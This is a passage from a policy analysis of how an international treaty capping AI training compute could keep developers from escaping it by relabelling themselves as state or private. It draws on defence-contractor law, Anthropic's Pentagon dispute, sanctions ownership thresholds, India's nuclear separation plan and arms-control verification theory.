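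1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Under these conditions, the defence covers only a particular design choice, not the rest of the contractor's business. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. If the helicopters happen to have hatches that open outwards, the government did not choose that feature, so the defence does not apply.

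A treaty could adapt the conditions to AI by exempting a training run only if a ministry had approved its size and purpose in advance, and the developer had kept to the plan and disclosed the dangers it knew about. A general-purpose model that the Pentagon bought off the shelf would be treated like the stock helicopter, so the 2025 agreements alone would exempt very little. A friendly ministry could still approve a plan that the company had written for itself. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a rubber stamp does not count as approval, but American judges could examine the US Navy's records, while foreign governments checking an AI exemption might have no records to examine.

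It may also be unclear whether the ordinary rules still apply to a private company when a government orders it to do security work. British security agencies obtained phone and internet records in bulk from telecoms operators. The British government argued that EU privacy law did not apply, because EU law leaves national security to the member states and the relevant directive excludes state security activities. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive did apply, because it regulates what operators do with data, including handing records to security agencies. The exclusion covered only the state's own activities, such as intercepting messages without placing any duty on the operators.

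The same court had reached the opposite result in 2006, in a case about airlines that sent passenger data to the United States. It explained in *Privacy International* that the older law excluded data processing for public security no matter who did it. Drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice of wording. If they exempted "activities of the state in the field of defence", a company would still be bound under the court's reasoning, even if a ministry had ordered the training run. The Council of Europe's wording, "matters relating to national defence", would probably exempt the company, as would the EU AI Act's exclusion for exclusively military systems.

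### What Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows about the cost

A company that relies on state backing has to keep the state's favour. Anthropic was a trusted supplier before it was designated a supply chain risk. A Pentagon agency had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

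On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to give way. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to designate it as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic thus faced two nearly opposite labels for the same models in the same week. From either label, an inspector would have learned about the state of the negotiations but almost nothing about what the company was training.

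Anthropic still refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Under a treaty that exempted defence contractors, Anthropic could have lost its exemption within days, perhaps in the middle of a training run that had been legal when it started. The exemption would also have strengthened the Pentagon's threat, because losing the contract would have meant stopping the run.

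American courts have since disagreed about how far the government may go. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and it also rejected the designation under one procurement statute. In September the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand for now because the statutes differ. The one in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, while the other covers the same kind of risk from "any person".

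The appeals court did not require the government to show malicious intent, though the dissenting judge would have, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

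The ruling may not last. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

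Supporters of the Pentagon see its demand as a normal condition of military work. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, had already written in April, in a post quoted by MeriTalk, that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

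Seventeen former national security officials disagreed in a court filing, warning that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If Thayer and Blanche are right, a company that claims a military exemption should expect to take military direction. It may have to take that direction anyway if the former officials are right, because refusing would be too dangerous.

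The dispute also created risks beyond the Pentagon's direct purchases. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, though this is a litigant's own estimate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption to their work.

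Foreign customers have a separate worry, which is that the US government could cut off their access. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it suspended the models for everybody, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Axios (2026) wrote that the two departments had treated the company in a way usually reserved for foreign adversaries.

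The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which can apply to a company without a defence contract, so the suspension was not a direct result of state backing. Still, it showed foreign users how quickly they could lose a model that Washington considered a security matter. A company that declared its main training run a military project would give them another reason to choose a different supplier. The company would also have to accept more secrecy. Researchers without a security clearance might have to leave the project, and those who stayed might be unable to publish their results.

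Anthropic's experience is a single, unusually hostile case, so it probably overstates what most companies would have to give up for a defence contract. RUSI observes that giving the government early access to a model can bring commercial advantages, including in winning government contracts, and that OpenAI, Google and others have largely kept quiet and sought their own deals. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. A developer that accepts every lawful military use and sells mostly at home would give up little for a defence contract. Developers that place the fewest limits on military use of their models would therefore give up the least to qualify for a contractor exemption.

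## Can better definitions of state and private stop relabelling?

If a treaty exempted only developers in which the state owned most of the shares, none of the four companies that signed Pentagon agreements in 2025 would qualify. This is the best argument for trying to fix an owner-based exemption before abandoning it. Several of the evasions described so far depend on loose wording, which drafters can tighten. A new definition would be good enough if it made changing status so burdensome, or a successful challenge so likely, that relabelling was no longer worthwhile.

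Officials who enforce US sanctions have dealt with a similar problem for years. A sanctioned owner can try to free a company from sanctions by giving up ownership on paper, just as a state could try to relabel its laboratory as private under a treaty that bound states more tightly than companies. Sanctions are therefore useful evidence about relabelling state developers as private. They offer little evidence about the reverse, since companies have no reason to seek a sanctioned owner.

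### Share thresholds

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps lists of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze, or "block". OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) automatically extends the freeze to any entity in which blocked persons directly or indirectly own 50 percent or more. Their stakes count together, so the rule covers a company in which one blocked person holds 30 percent and another holds 20. The 50 percent test applies separately at each step in a chain of ownership. If a blocked person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule covers both companies, even though the person's economic share of B is only a quarter.

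The Commerce Department used a weaker test for the export restrictions on its Entity List. The restrictions covered a listed company's branches, but they covered its separately incorporated subsidiaries only if the department listed them too. The department explained in its new rule (Federal Register, 2025) that listed companies could get around the restrictions by setting up new foreign companies, and that it had to keep issuing rules to add these to the list. An AI treaty that bound "laboratories of the state" but not their subsidiaries would have the same weakness.

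The new rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025 and uses the same 50 percent ownership threshold as the Treasury. Exporters are strictly liable, so they have to find out who owns a foreign customer. An exporter who can't establish the percentage must resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping. The test depends on ownership, not control, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, so a company that listed parties control through board seats is not automatically covered. Such ties are only a warning sign that calls for further checks, though the Commerce Department can still list the company by name.

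The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year that November, after a wider trade agreement between the United States and China. The bureau then extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). It has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, so the restrictions will return after that date unless it acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the suspension to a deal in which China suspended its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals. Governments can evidently trade away a rule against relabelling, which is a reason to put an AI treaty's definition in the treaty itself rather than in each party's regulations.

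With a fixed percentage, owners also know exactly how much they need to sell. In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned the Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg and his holding company, Renova, which owned around 63 percent of the Swiss pump maker Sulzer, according to Swissinfo's *Sulzer ‘free from US sanctions’ after share buyback*. Within days, Sulzer (2018) announced that it would buy five million of its own shares from Renova, reducing Renova's stake to 48.83 percent. OFAC licensed the transfer on 11 April. By the next morning Sulzer was free of US sanctions, according to its *Transfer of shares completed* (2018).

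Sulzer kept the shares it had bought and so held 15.24 percent of its own stock. Renova's 48.83 percent stake was about 57.6 percent of the remaining shares. A company normally can't vote its own shares, so Renova may still have had most of the usable votes, unless it had agreed to limit them. Sulzer bought the shares openly under a Treasury licence, which it later cited as proof that Vekselberg did not control it. Still, a treaty with a share threshold would have to specify whether it counts all issued shares or only those that can vote.

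Four years later, the Polish government took a different view of the same minority shareholder. It sanctioned Sulzer's two Polish companies over Vekselberg's stake, according to Reuters' *Sulzer, Medmix sanctioned in Poland over Vekselberg ties* (2022). Sulzer (2022) cited the American licence and asked Poland to remove the companies from its sanctions list, but had to wind both down. Two parties to an AI treaty could likewise disagree about a developer even if they had the same facts.

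Several of Vekselberg's other holdings also ended up just under 50 percent. Kharon's *Divestments of Companies Owned by Sanctioned Russian Billionaire* (2019), a review of corporate records by a commercial data firm, found that his companies cut their stake in the property developer KORTROS from 74.9 to 49 percent. Renova's stake in a metalworking plant fell from 89.45 to 49.45 percent. In both cases some of the shares went to ComplexProm, a consulting firm run by current and former Renova executives. The records don't show whether Vekselberg still controlled the shares his companies gave up.

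Elena Shvetsova of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow found a similar pattern in a broader study of 125 Russian billionaires between February 2022 and January 2025. Of those under the toughest sanctions, 62 percent transferred assets to people or bodies affiliated with them, compared with 15 percent of those under no sanctions, according to Russia.Post's *Study Explores How Russian Billionaires Have Navigated Sanctions* (2026). Sanctions probably don't explain the whole difference, because governments were more likely to sanction the richest billionaires, whose businesses depended more on foreign markets.

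Owners can also move their holdings to places where outsiders can't see what percentage they own. *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs* (Gelfand, 2026) summarises research on 71 companies controlled by oligarchs. Sanctioned firms operating in EU countries that made companies disclose their real owners increased their number of subsidiaries in tax havens by 55 to 200 percent compared with sanctioned firms that faced no such rules. The oil company Rosneft reported 22 subsidiaries, but the researchers found 632. A treaty with a share threshold would need all its parties to disclose owners, including their own sovereign funds.

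Even when the owner really sells, the ownership threshold is less useful in an AI treaty than in sanctions. Sanctions are meant to put pressure on the owner, and Renova did lose five million Sulzer shares, but an AI treaty is meant to limit the model. If a ministry reduces its stake in a laboratory from 60 to 49 percent, it loses some dividends and perhaps some votes, but the training run continues unchanged.

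A high ownership threshold works better against private-to-state relabelling. If an exemption required majority state ownership, a company worth $3 trillion would have to transfer about $1.5 trillion of shares to the government. But it could try to qualify through a subsidiary. Suppose it founds one with $1,000 of capital, sells the state 51 percent for $510 and rents the subsidiary the computers for one training run. The state then owns most of the legal entity that trains the model. To prevent this, drafters would have to base the test on who supplied the money, machines and staff rather than on who owns the shares.

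If the threshold were lowered so that a 10 percent state stake made a laboratory a state developer, a state would have to sell nearly all of its laboratory to escape a limit on state developers, but a company could obtain a state exemption by transferring only a tenth of its shares to the state. Drafters could instead set two thresholds, with extra duties starting at a 10 percent state stake and exemptions requiring full state ownership.

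### Tests of control, funding and function

The Treasury now also looks beyond share counts. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) deals with owners who give up their property only on paper. In one example, a sanctioned oligarch transferred his private jet to a trust for his unsanctioned wife but kept travelling in it. Another sanctioned businessman, Vladimir Potanin, transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each benefiting one of his young children, and OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in them.

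The guidance lists warning signs, such as a price that unrelated parties would not have agreed, a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, or the old owner's continued involvement. No sign or combination of signs is conclusive. Much of this would also apply to a privatised AI laboratory. Inspectors could ask what the buyers paid, whether the sale came just before the treaty took effect and whether the ministry still approves the research plans.

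The law firm Davis Polk objects that the guidance weakens a clear rule. Under the older guidance, a company was not automatically blocked if a blocked person controlled it without owning a majority. Davis Polk now sees no obvious limit to the exception for shams. Many of the warning signs have innocent explanations, and OFAC gives no examples of how to resolve them. The firm says OFAC also pursued people who had relied on legal advice based on the earlier public guidance.

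A vague test would cause more trouble in a treaty, because each government could call its rival's companies state developers and its own companies private. A developer would also want to know its status before spending a billion dollars on a training run. But a precise line allowed Sulzer's lawyers to stop at 48.83 percent. Drafters could keep the share threshold as the ordinary rule and use the broader test only when a developer has recently changed owners, though that would not help with a company the state had founded as a private front.

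OFAC has also negotiated changes to who owns and controls a company. In January 2019 it lifted sanctions on the energy and metals group En+ and two related companies after the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska reduced his stakes. En+ Group (2019) lists the end of his control as a separate condition. Most directors of En+ and its aluminium company Rusal also had to be independent, according to International Trade Insights (2019). An AI treaty could require an independent board when a state laboratory becomes a company. But OFAC could keep the sanctions in place until Deripaska complied, and the other parties to a treaty might have no similar way to put pressure on a laboratory abroad.

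Existing international law offers two narrower tests. The law of state responsibility can attribute a company's conduct to a state that directed or controlled that particular conduct. World Trade Organization rulings on subsidies treat a company as a "public body" if it has governmental authority, which majority state ownership alone does not establish.

An AI treaty could look at control, funding or function, and the choice matters a great deal. The developers below are invented.

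| Developer | State owns at least half | State controls it | Most income comes from the state | Does any work for the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Former state laboratory that its managers now own, with the ministry as sole customer | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up that has found no customer except the army | No | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot company with one small defence contract | No | No | No | Yes |
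| Company with a 49 percent state shareholder and only private customers | No | Possibly | No | No |

A funding test works fairly well against both routes. It catches the former state laboratory, and it denies the chatbot company an exemption based on a small contract. It would also have denied one to Anthropic, whose Pentagon agreement was tiny next to its revenue. However, a ministry could get around the test by letting its company sell enough to the public, or by giving it cheap computing power that never appears as income. A company seeking an exemption could put its training run in a subsidiary whose only customer is the government. The treaty would therefore have to count support in kind and treat a corporate group as one developer.

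The AI convention's test for private actors "acting on their behalf" comes close to the last column, because the Council of Europe's explanatory report extends the phrase to "public procurement and contracting". Read literally, the test could cover a company merely because it sells software to a ministry. In the convention, that breadth only adds duties.

The same words would have the opposite effect in an exemption. If a treaty exempted armed forces and "private actors acting on their behalf", all four Pentagon suppliers could claim to qualify. So could any of the 1,560 organisations in the Georgetown count of AI-related contracts with China's armed forces. If the treaty put stricter duties on states, this wording would cover fronts, but it would also impose the state's duties on hundreds of ordinary suppliers. A narrower test would exclude those suppliers but miss more fronts.

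### Lists, locked status and purpose clauses

Parties could avoid some of these arguments by attaching a list of named developers to the treaty. A list of exempt state laboratories would do much to block the private-to-state route if each new entry needed the other parties' consent, because a company could no longer qualify by persuading only its own government. The company might still send its engineers to a listed laboratory and later bring back the model they built there, so the exemption would have to restrict commercial use.

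A list of state developers subject to stricter rules would be much weaker, because the state could immediately found a company that isn't on it. Listed companies could escape the Entity List in the same way before the Affiliates Rule. Someone would have to keep updating the list of state developers, and the state would have no reason to report the new company.

Having an outside body classify developers could help prevent relabelling. A committee of officials from several US departments manages the Entity List, adding an organisation by majority vote but removing one only by unanimous vote. A treaty commission could likewise place a developer under the stricter rule by majority vote and release it only by unanimous vote. But the US committee judges foreign organisations for one government, whereas a treaty commission would judge its own members' developers, often with evidence that only those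 members held. Rivals could also vote to burden a genuine private company, so the commission would need independent members and some form of appeal.

Another option is to lock a developer's status, much as Italy proposed for converted merchant ships in 1907. A state laboratory that began work under the stricter rule would stay under it after a sale, and a company would keep its duties even if the state bought it. This works against relabelling in either direction for existing developers, but AI staff can leave one organisation and start another, as the founder of Sichuan Tengden did. A new company would escape the lock if it applied only to the old one, but applying it to every departing engineer would tie people to their former employers' legal status. The best compromise may be to apply the lock to the model weights and any unfinished training run, and to accept that a new project can start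 without it.

Companies have routed income through particular countries to get lower tax rates under those countries' treaties. Article 7 of the OECD's multilateral tax convention, which modifies many existing tax treaties at once, addresses this with a test of motive called the principal-purpose test. An authority can deny a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude, from all the facts, that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. Tax therefore doesn't have to be the only motive, or even the main one. The taxpayer still keeps the benefit if it is established that granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the relevant treaty provisions.

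An AI treaty could say that a transfer, contract or designation does not reduce a developer's duties if reducing them was one of its principal purposes. This rule would apply to a ministry that closed its laboratory a month after the treaty took effect and hired a new company to finish the same training run. It would also apply to a company that gave a ministry formal ownership of a project but kept all the commercial rights, much as Allergan did with its patents.

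But the clause would not cover arrangements that developers made for other reasons, such as the Pentagon agreements of 2025. A state could also say, perhaps truthfully, that it moved work into a company to attract investment. Because of the words "one of", that motive would not save the arrangement if the state also meant to avoid the treaty's limits, but the other parties would still have to infer that intent from incomplete evidence.

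Unlike a tax authority, a government could not take back the benefit even if it proved the motive. It could only cite the clause when protesting, asking for an inspection or suspending its own treaty obligations.

### India's nuclear separation plan

India's 2006 plan for separating its nuclear facilities is an example of a state deciding which of its own facilities an agreement will cover. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2005 it agreed with the United States to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and to place the civilian ones under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, it expected access to foreign nuclear fuel and technology.

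In March 2006 the Indian government declared 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors civilian, counting both operating reactors and those under construction. Four of the 14 were already under inspection, and another two, supplied by Russia, would have been inspected anyway. So the plan added eight reactors to inspection and left out another eight. It also left out two fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, and the Dhruva research reactor, a source of plutonium for weapons.

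The plan could not use ownership to separate civilian facilities from strategic ones, because all the power reactors belonged to the state's nuclear programme. It instead defined a civilian facility as one that India had decided was not relevant to its strategic programme. India promised to place future civilian reactors under inspection, but its government kept the sole right to decide which reactors were civilian.

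The plan still placed some limits on India. India put all 14 reactors under inspection by the end of 2014 and had agreed that inspections would be permanent, although it reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stopped. Supporters could point out that eight more reactors came under inspection and that India could not easily withdraw them. That is compatible with the critics' reply that foreign fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for the uninspected ones.

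For an AI treaty, India's plan is mainly relevant to the private-to-state route, because it exempted reactors labelled military. India could also decide how to label future reactors, and a government with the same right over AI projects could call any company's next project strategic. India's discretion mattered less at first, because countries build reactors slowly and most of those that mattered in 2006 were on the list. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a list of existing projects would soon be out of date, and whoever classified the new ones would decide most of what the treaty covered.

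### An asymmetric rule

Drafters could keep an owner-based distinction but remove the reward for claiming state status. Under an asymmetric rule, ties to a state can add duties but never remove them. For example, a treaty might forbid all developers from training a model using more than 10^26 operations, and also require developers with state ties to report each run above 10^25 operations to the other parties. A company that won a defence contract, or was bought outright by the state, would still have to obey the cap and would also have to report.

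This closes the private-to-state route, because the treaty no longer has a state exemption for a company to claim. Under the earlier condition, relabelling is worthwhile when V > C + pF. The value of the new label (V) is now zero or less, so the company gains nothing even if the change is free and nobody challenges it.

The rule also makes a broad look-through test much safer. If the test wrongly treats an ordinary supplier as a state developer, the supplier has to file unnecessary reports but is still bound by the cap. The Affiliates Rule handles mixed ownership in a similar way. Under its text in the Federal Register, a company with several listed owners faces the most restrictive licence requirement that applies to any of them, even if one of them would have qualified for an exception.

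The state-to-private route stays open, because a state can still avoid the extra duties by hiding its ties to a company. Its gain depends on the size of those duties. In the example, the state would avoid reporting some runs, but the company would still be subject to the cap. If developers with state ties instead had a cap of 10^25 operations and everyone else had a cap of 10^26, a company that hid its state ties could train with ten times as many operations. Drafters can keep this incentive small by setting the same cap for everyone and using state ties only to add reporting or inspection.

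Even light extra duties could lead some companies to turn down defence contracts to avoid the reports, and some ministries to replace open contracts with informal support that is harder to trace. The common cap must also have no other exemptions. If a separate clause excluded "matters relating to national defence", a company could again escape the cap by finding a ministry willing to call its training run defence work.

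## Why do governments want some developers exempt by owner?

An asymmetric rule works only if governments accept a cap on their own military laboratories, and some may refuse. Defenders of owner-based exemptions make four main arguments. First, a government might refuse to join a treaty that covers its armed forces. Second, inspectors at a military laboratory may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Third, a government can make promises about its own agencies more easily than about companies. Fourth, rules for civilian AI may be ready years before rules for military AI.

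Worries about secrecy are a reason to exempt state laboratories, while the difficulty of binding companies is a reason to exempt private developers. A treaty with every exemption these four arguments support would cover almost no developers.

### Participation

A treaty with a large exemption may restrain more developers than a strict treaty that important countries refuse to join. Suppose the eight frontier developers are six companies and two military laboratories, and the two countries with military laboratories also host five of the companies. If both countries reject a treaty without a military exemption, it covers only one company. If they both join a treaty that exempts military laboratories, it covers all six companies.

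The benefit shrinks if companies can claim the exemption too. If contractors count as military developers and four of the six companies take defence contracts, the treaty covers only the other two.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that military exemptions recur in the AI rules of the places it surveyed. Separate rules for defence and security often apply instead, but governments frequently don't publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether they exist. A treaty that covered military laboratories would therefore require many governments to accept more than they have accepted at home.

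The Council of Europe's negotiations show how a threat to stay out can change a treaty's coverage, though the main dispute was over companies rather than armies. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews, reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors by default, while American negotiators demanded an opt-in, under which companies would be covered only if their own government chose to include them (Squire Patton Boggs, 2024).

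As observers, the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan had no vote, but they could refuse to sign. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that they and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the convention applied to private companies, and that a meeting in January 2024 ended in stalemate. The Europeans wanted American support because the leading AI companies were American. They also feared that letting the United States exempt those companies would fundamentally weaken the treaty.

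The proposed compromise was an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless their government excluded them. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* describes it as the Commission's offer to meet American concerns, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* says the United States had advocated it. Both could be right if the United States took up an idea that came from the Commission.

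In the final text, the Europeans conceded most of what the Americans wanted. A government may decline to apply the convention's main chapters to companies, but it has to declare that choice and take other appropriate measures. Under a pure opt-in, it would not have had to do either.

EU governments gave up little with this concession, because their companies would have to obey the AI Act whatever the convention required. Hoxtell reports that many of these governments, including Germany and France, also cared more about wide membership than about an ambitious text. Campaign groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned that the treaty could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. Negotiators of a training cap would have no existing law like the AI Act to cover the developers they exempted.

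All five governments that threatened to stay out have signed the convention, but none had ratified it by late October 2026, so it did not yet bind them. They might have signed a stricter text without the concession. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* reports that more rigid human rights treaties generally attract fewer ratifications, but a flexible text evidently doesn't guarantee them.

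The episode is weaker evidence about military programmes. The Council of Europe's statute already excluded defence from its remit, so no government had to threaten to leave the talks over it. Even so, a major power would probably resist a cap on its military laboratories.

That resistance would justify a use-based exemption better than an owner-based one. A government that wants to protect its weapons projects needs them exempt even when a contractor runs them, but it doesn't need to exempt a state laboratory that builds software for hospitals.

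A military exemption can also discourage governments from joining a treaty. A government that most fears its rival's military laboratory has little reason to limit its own companies if the treaty exempts that laboratory.

### Inspectors may learn too much

Governments can have honest reasons for refusing inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a serious military advantage. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

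Their model has two rival governments. One might secretly build a weapon, and the other offers it better terms in exchange for restraint. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, the first government has no incentive to cheat if

[q + d(1 − q)]R ≥ qG − k

where q is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, d is the chance that the other side detects work that hasn't yet succeeded, and R is the reward for restraint, which a caught cheater loses. G is the gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work. The cheater also loses the reward if it succeeds, because the model assumes that a finished weapon quickly becomes known.

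Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 0.1, R is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right-hand side is 4 and the left-hand side is 1 + 9d, so the deal needs a detection chance of at least one third. If the work goes faster and q rises to 0.2, the right-hand side becomes 9 and the left-hand side becomes 2 + 8d, so the detection chance has to be at least 0.875.

Now suppose that any inspections thorough enough to raise the detection chance, d, above 0.5 would reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. In the slow case, the two governments can agree on inspections with a detection chance between one third and one half. In the fast case, no level of inspection satisfies both. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but a training run that takes months and could bring a large military advantage may be closer to the fast case.

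Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections of these sites even after it suspended its weapons programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

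Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. But the naval powers did limit their largest warships, since spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship without inspectors.

Ownership matters in this theory because it affects what else is on the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a country where civilian firms with no security role run the relevant facilities with one where the military runs them. Inspections are riskier for the second country because inspectors may also learn about its other weapons, corruption or dissent in the ranks. This risk is the best reason for treating a military laboratory differently from a company.

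But ownership is only a rough guide to which secrets an inspector might find. Anthropic, a private company, had models on classified military networks before its dispute with the Pentagon. Inspecting those systems would probably have revealed more secrets than inspecting a government-owned laboratory that worked on crop diseases.

Under the theory, the rule can also apply at sites closed to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Iran was still forbidden to build a bomb at those bases.

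An AI treaty could do the same by applying its cap to military laboratories without opening them to ordinary inspections. A defector's evidence of a training run above the cap would then prove a breach, as such evidence did with Biopreparat. But a government that keeps an unverified promise may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and a government that expects this may refuse to sign.

### Can anyone tell a military model from a civilian one?

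*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties, distinguishability and integration, to explain why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly it can be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many uses.

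Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology with poor distinguishability, and if it is also highly integrated, they learn more about other things in the process. Vaynman and Volpe compared 29 cases drawn from 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart | Best prospects for a treaty (2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970) | Possible with intelligence or restricted inspections (16 cases, including warships) |
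| The versions are hard to tell apart | Possible with intrusive inspections (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | "Dead zone", where treaties almost always fail (5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons) |

Space technology moved from the best category into the dead zone. In the 1960s, American intelligence could fairly easily tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the planned Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that.

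A general-purpose AI model does badly on both measures. Developers train military and civilian models in the same way and can cheaply adapt a copy of a civilian model for military work, so the model that helps plan an air strike may begin as the same file as the one that answers a shop's emails. Armed forces can use one model for coding, logistics and intelligence analysis, so an inspector who studied it closely might learn about all three.

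Vaynman and Volpe expect verifying limits on AI to be an insurmountable problem. Their pessimism deserves weight, but it goes beyond their data. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as communications and stealth, and they describe AI as enabling many other capabilities. However, they expected most of the excluded technologies to fall into the dead zone, so including them might have strengthened their case.

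A more important limit for an AI treaty is that Coe and Vaynman's dead zone assumes negotiators want to restrict military uses and leave civilian ones alone. A cap on training compute that binds every developer doesn't require anyone to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman give a similar example in a footnote. The powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, at enormous economic cost. Any vehicle factory would then have been a violation. A cap on frontier training would also restrict civilian work, since companies would give up the largest models, and governments would have to judge whether the safety was worth that loss.

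An owner-based exemption brings the difficulty back, because inspectors who found a training run above the cap would have to work out whether the developer really was a military one. The exemption would keep inspectors out of some sensitive sites but make violations harder to recognise everywhere else.

It wouldn't remove the risk of espionage at companies, either. Vaynman and Volpe point out that inspections of civilian drone factories could reveal commercial secrets and how quickly a country could produce military drones in wartime. An inspector at a leading AI company could likewise learn about a country's capacity for military AI.

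A universal cap would still need a way to count training compute in military data centres. Spies might notice a new data centre, but they couldn't easily tell from outside what it was computing. Negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had a comparable problem at missile factories. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. American officials instead devised a sensor for a factory exit that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

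The equivalent for AI would be a meter that reported only whether a training run had passed the limit, without revealing the model's weights, data or purpose. Both sides would have to trust the meter, but the host government might tamper with it and the inspecting government might use it to spy. A neutral inspectorate could run it, but a government would have reason to suspect the inspectors too, because the CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq.

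Vaynman and Volpe found other restrictions that made inspections tolerable. Under the Korean armistice, teams could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. INF inspections stopped after a set period. These examples suggest that a government worried about secrecy should first ask for narrower inspections, and that an exemption makes sense only if the government finds every form of inspection unacceptable and the other parties would reject an unverified promise.

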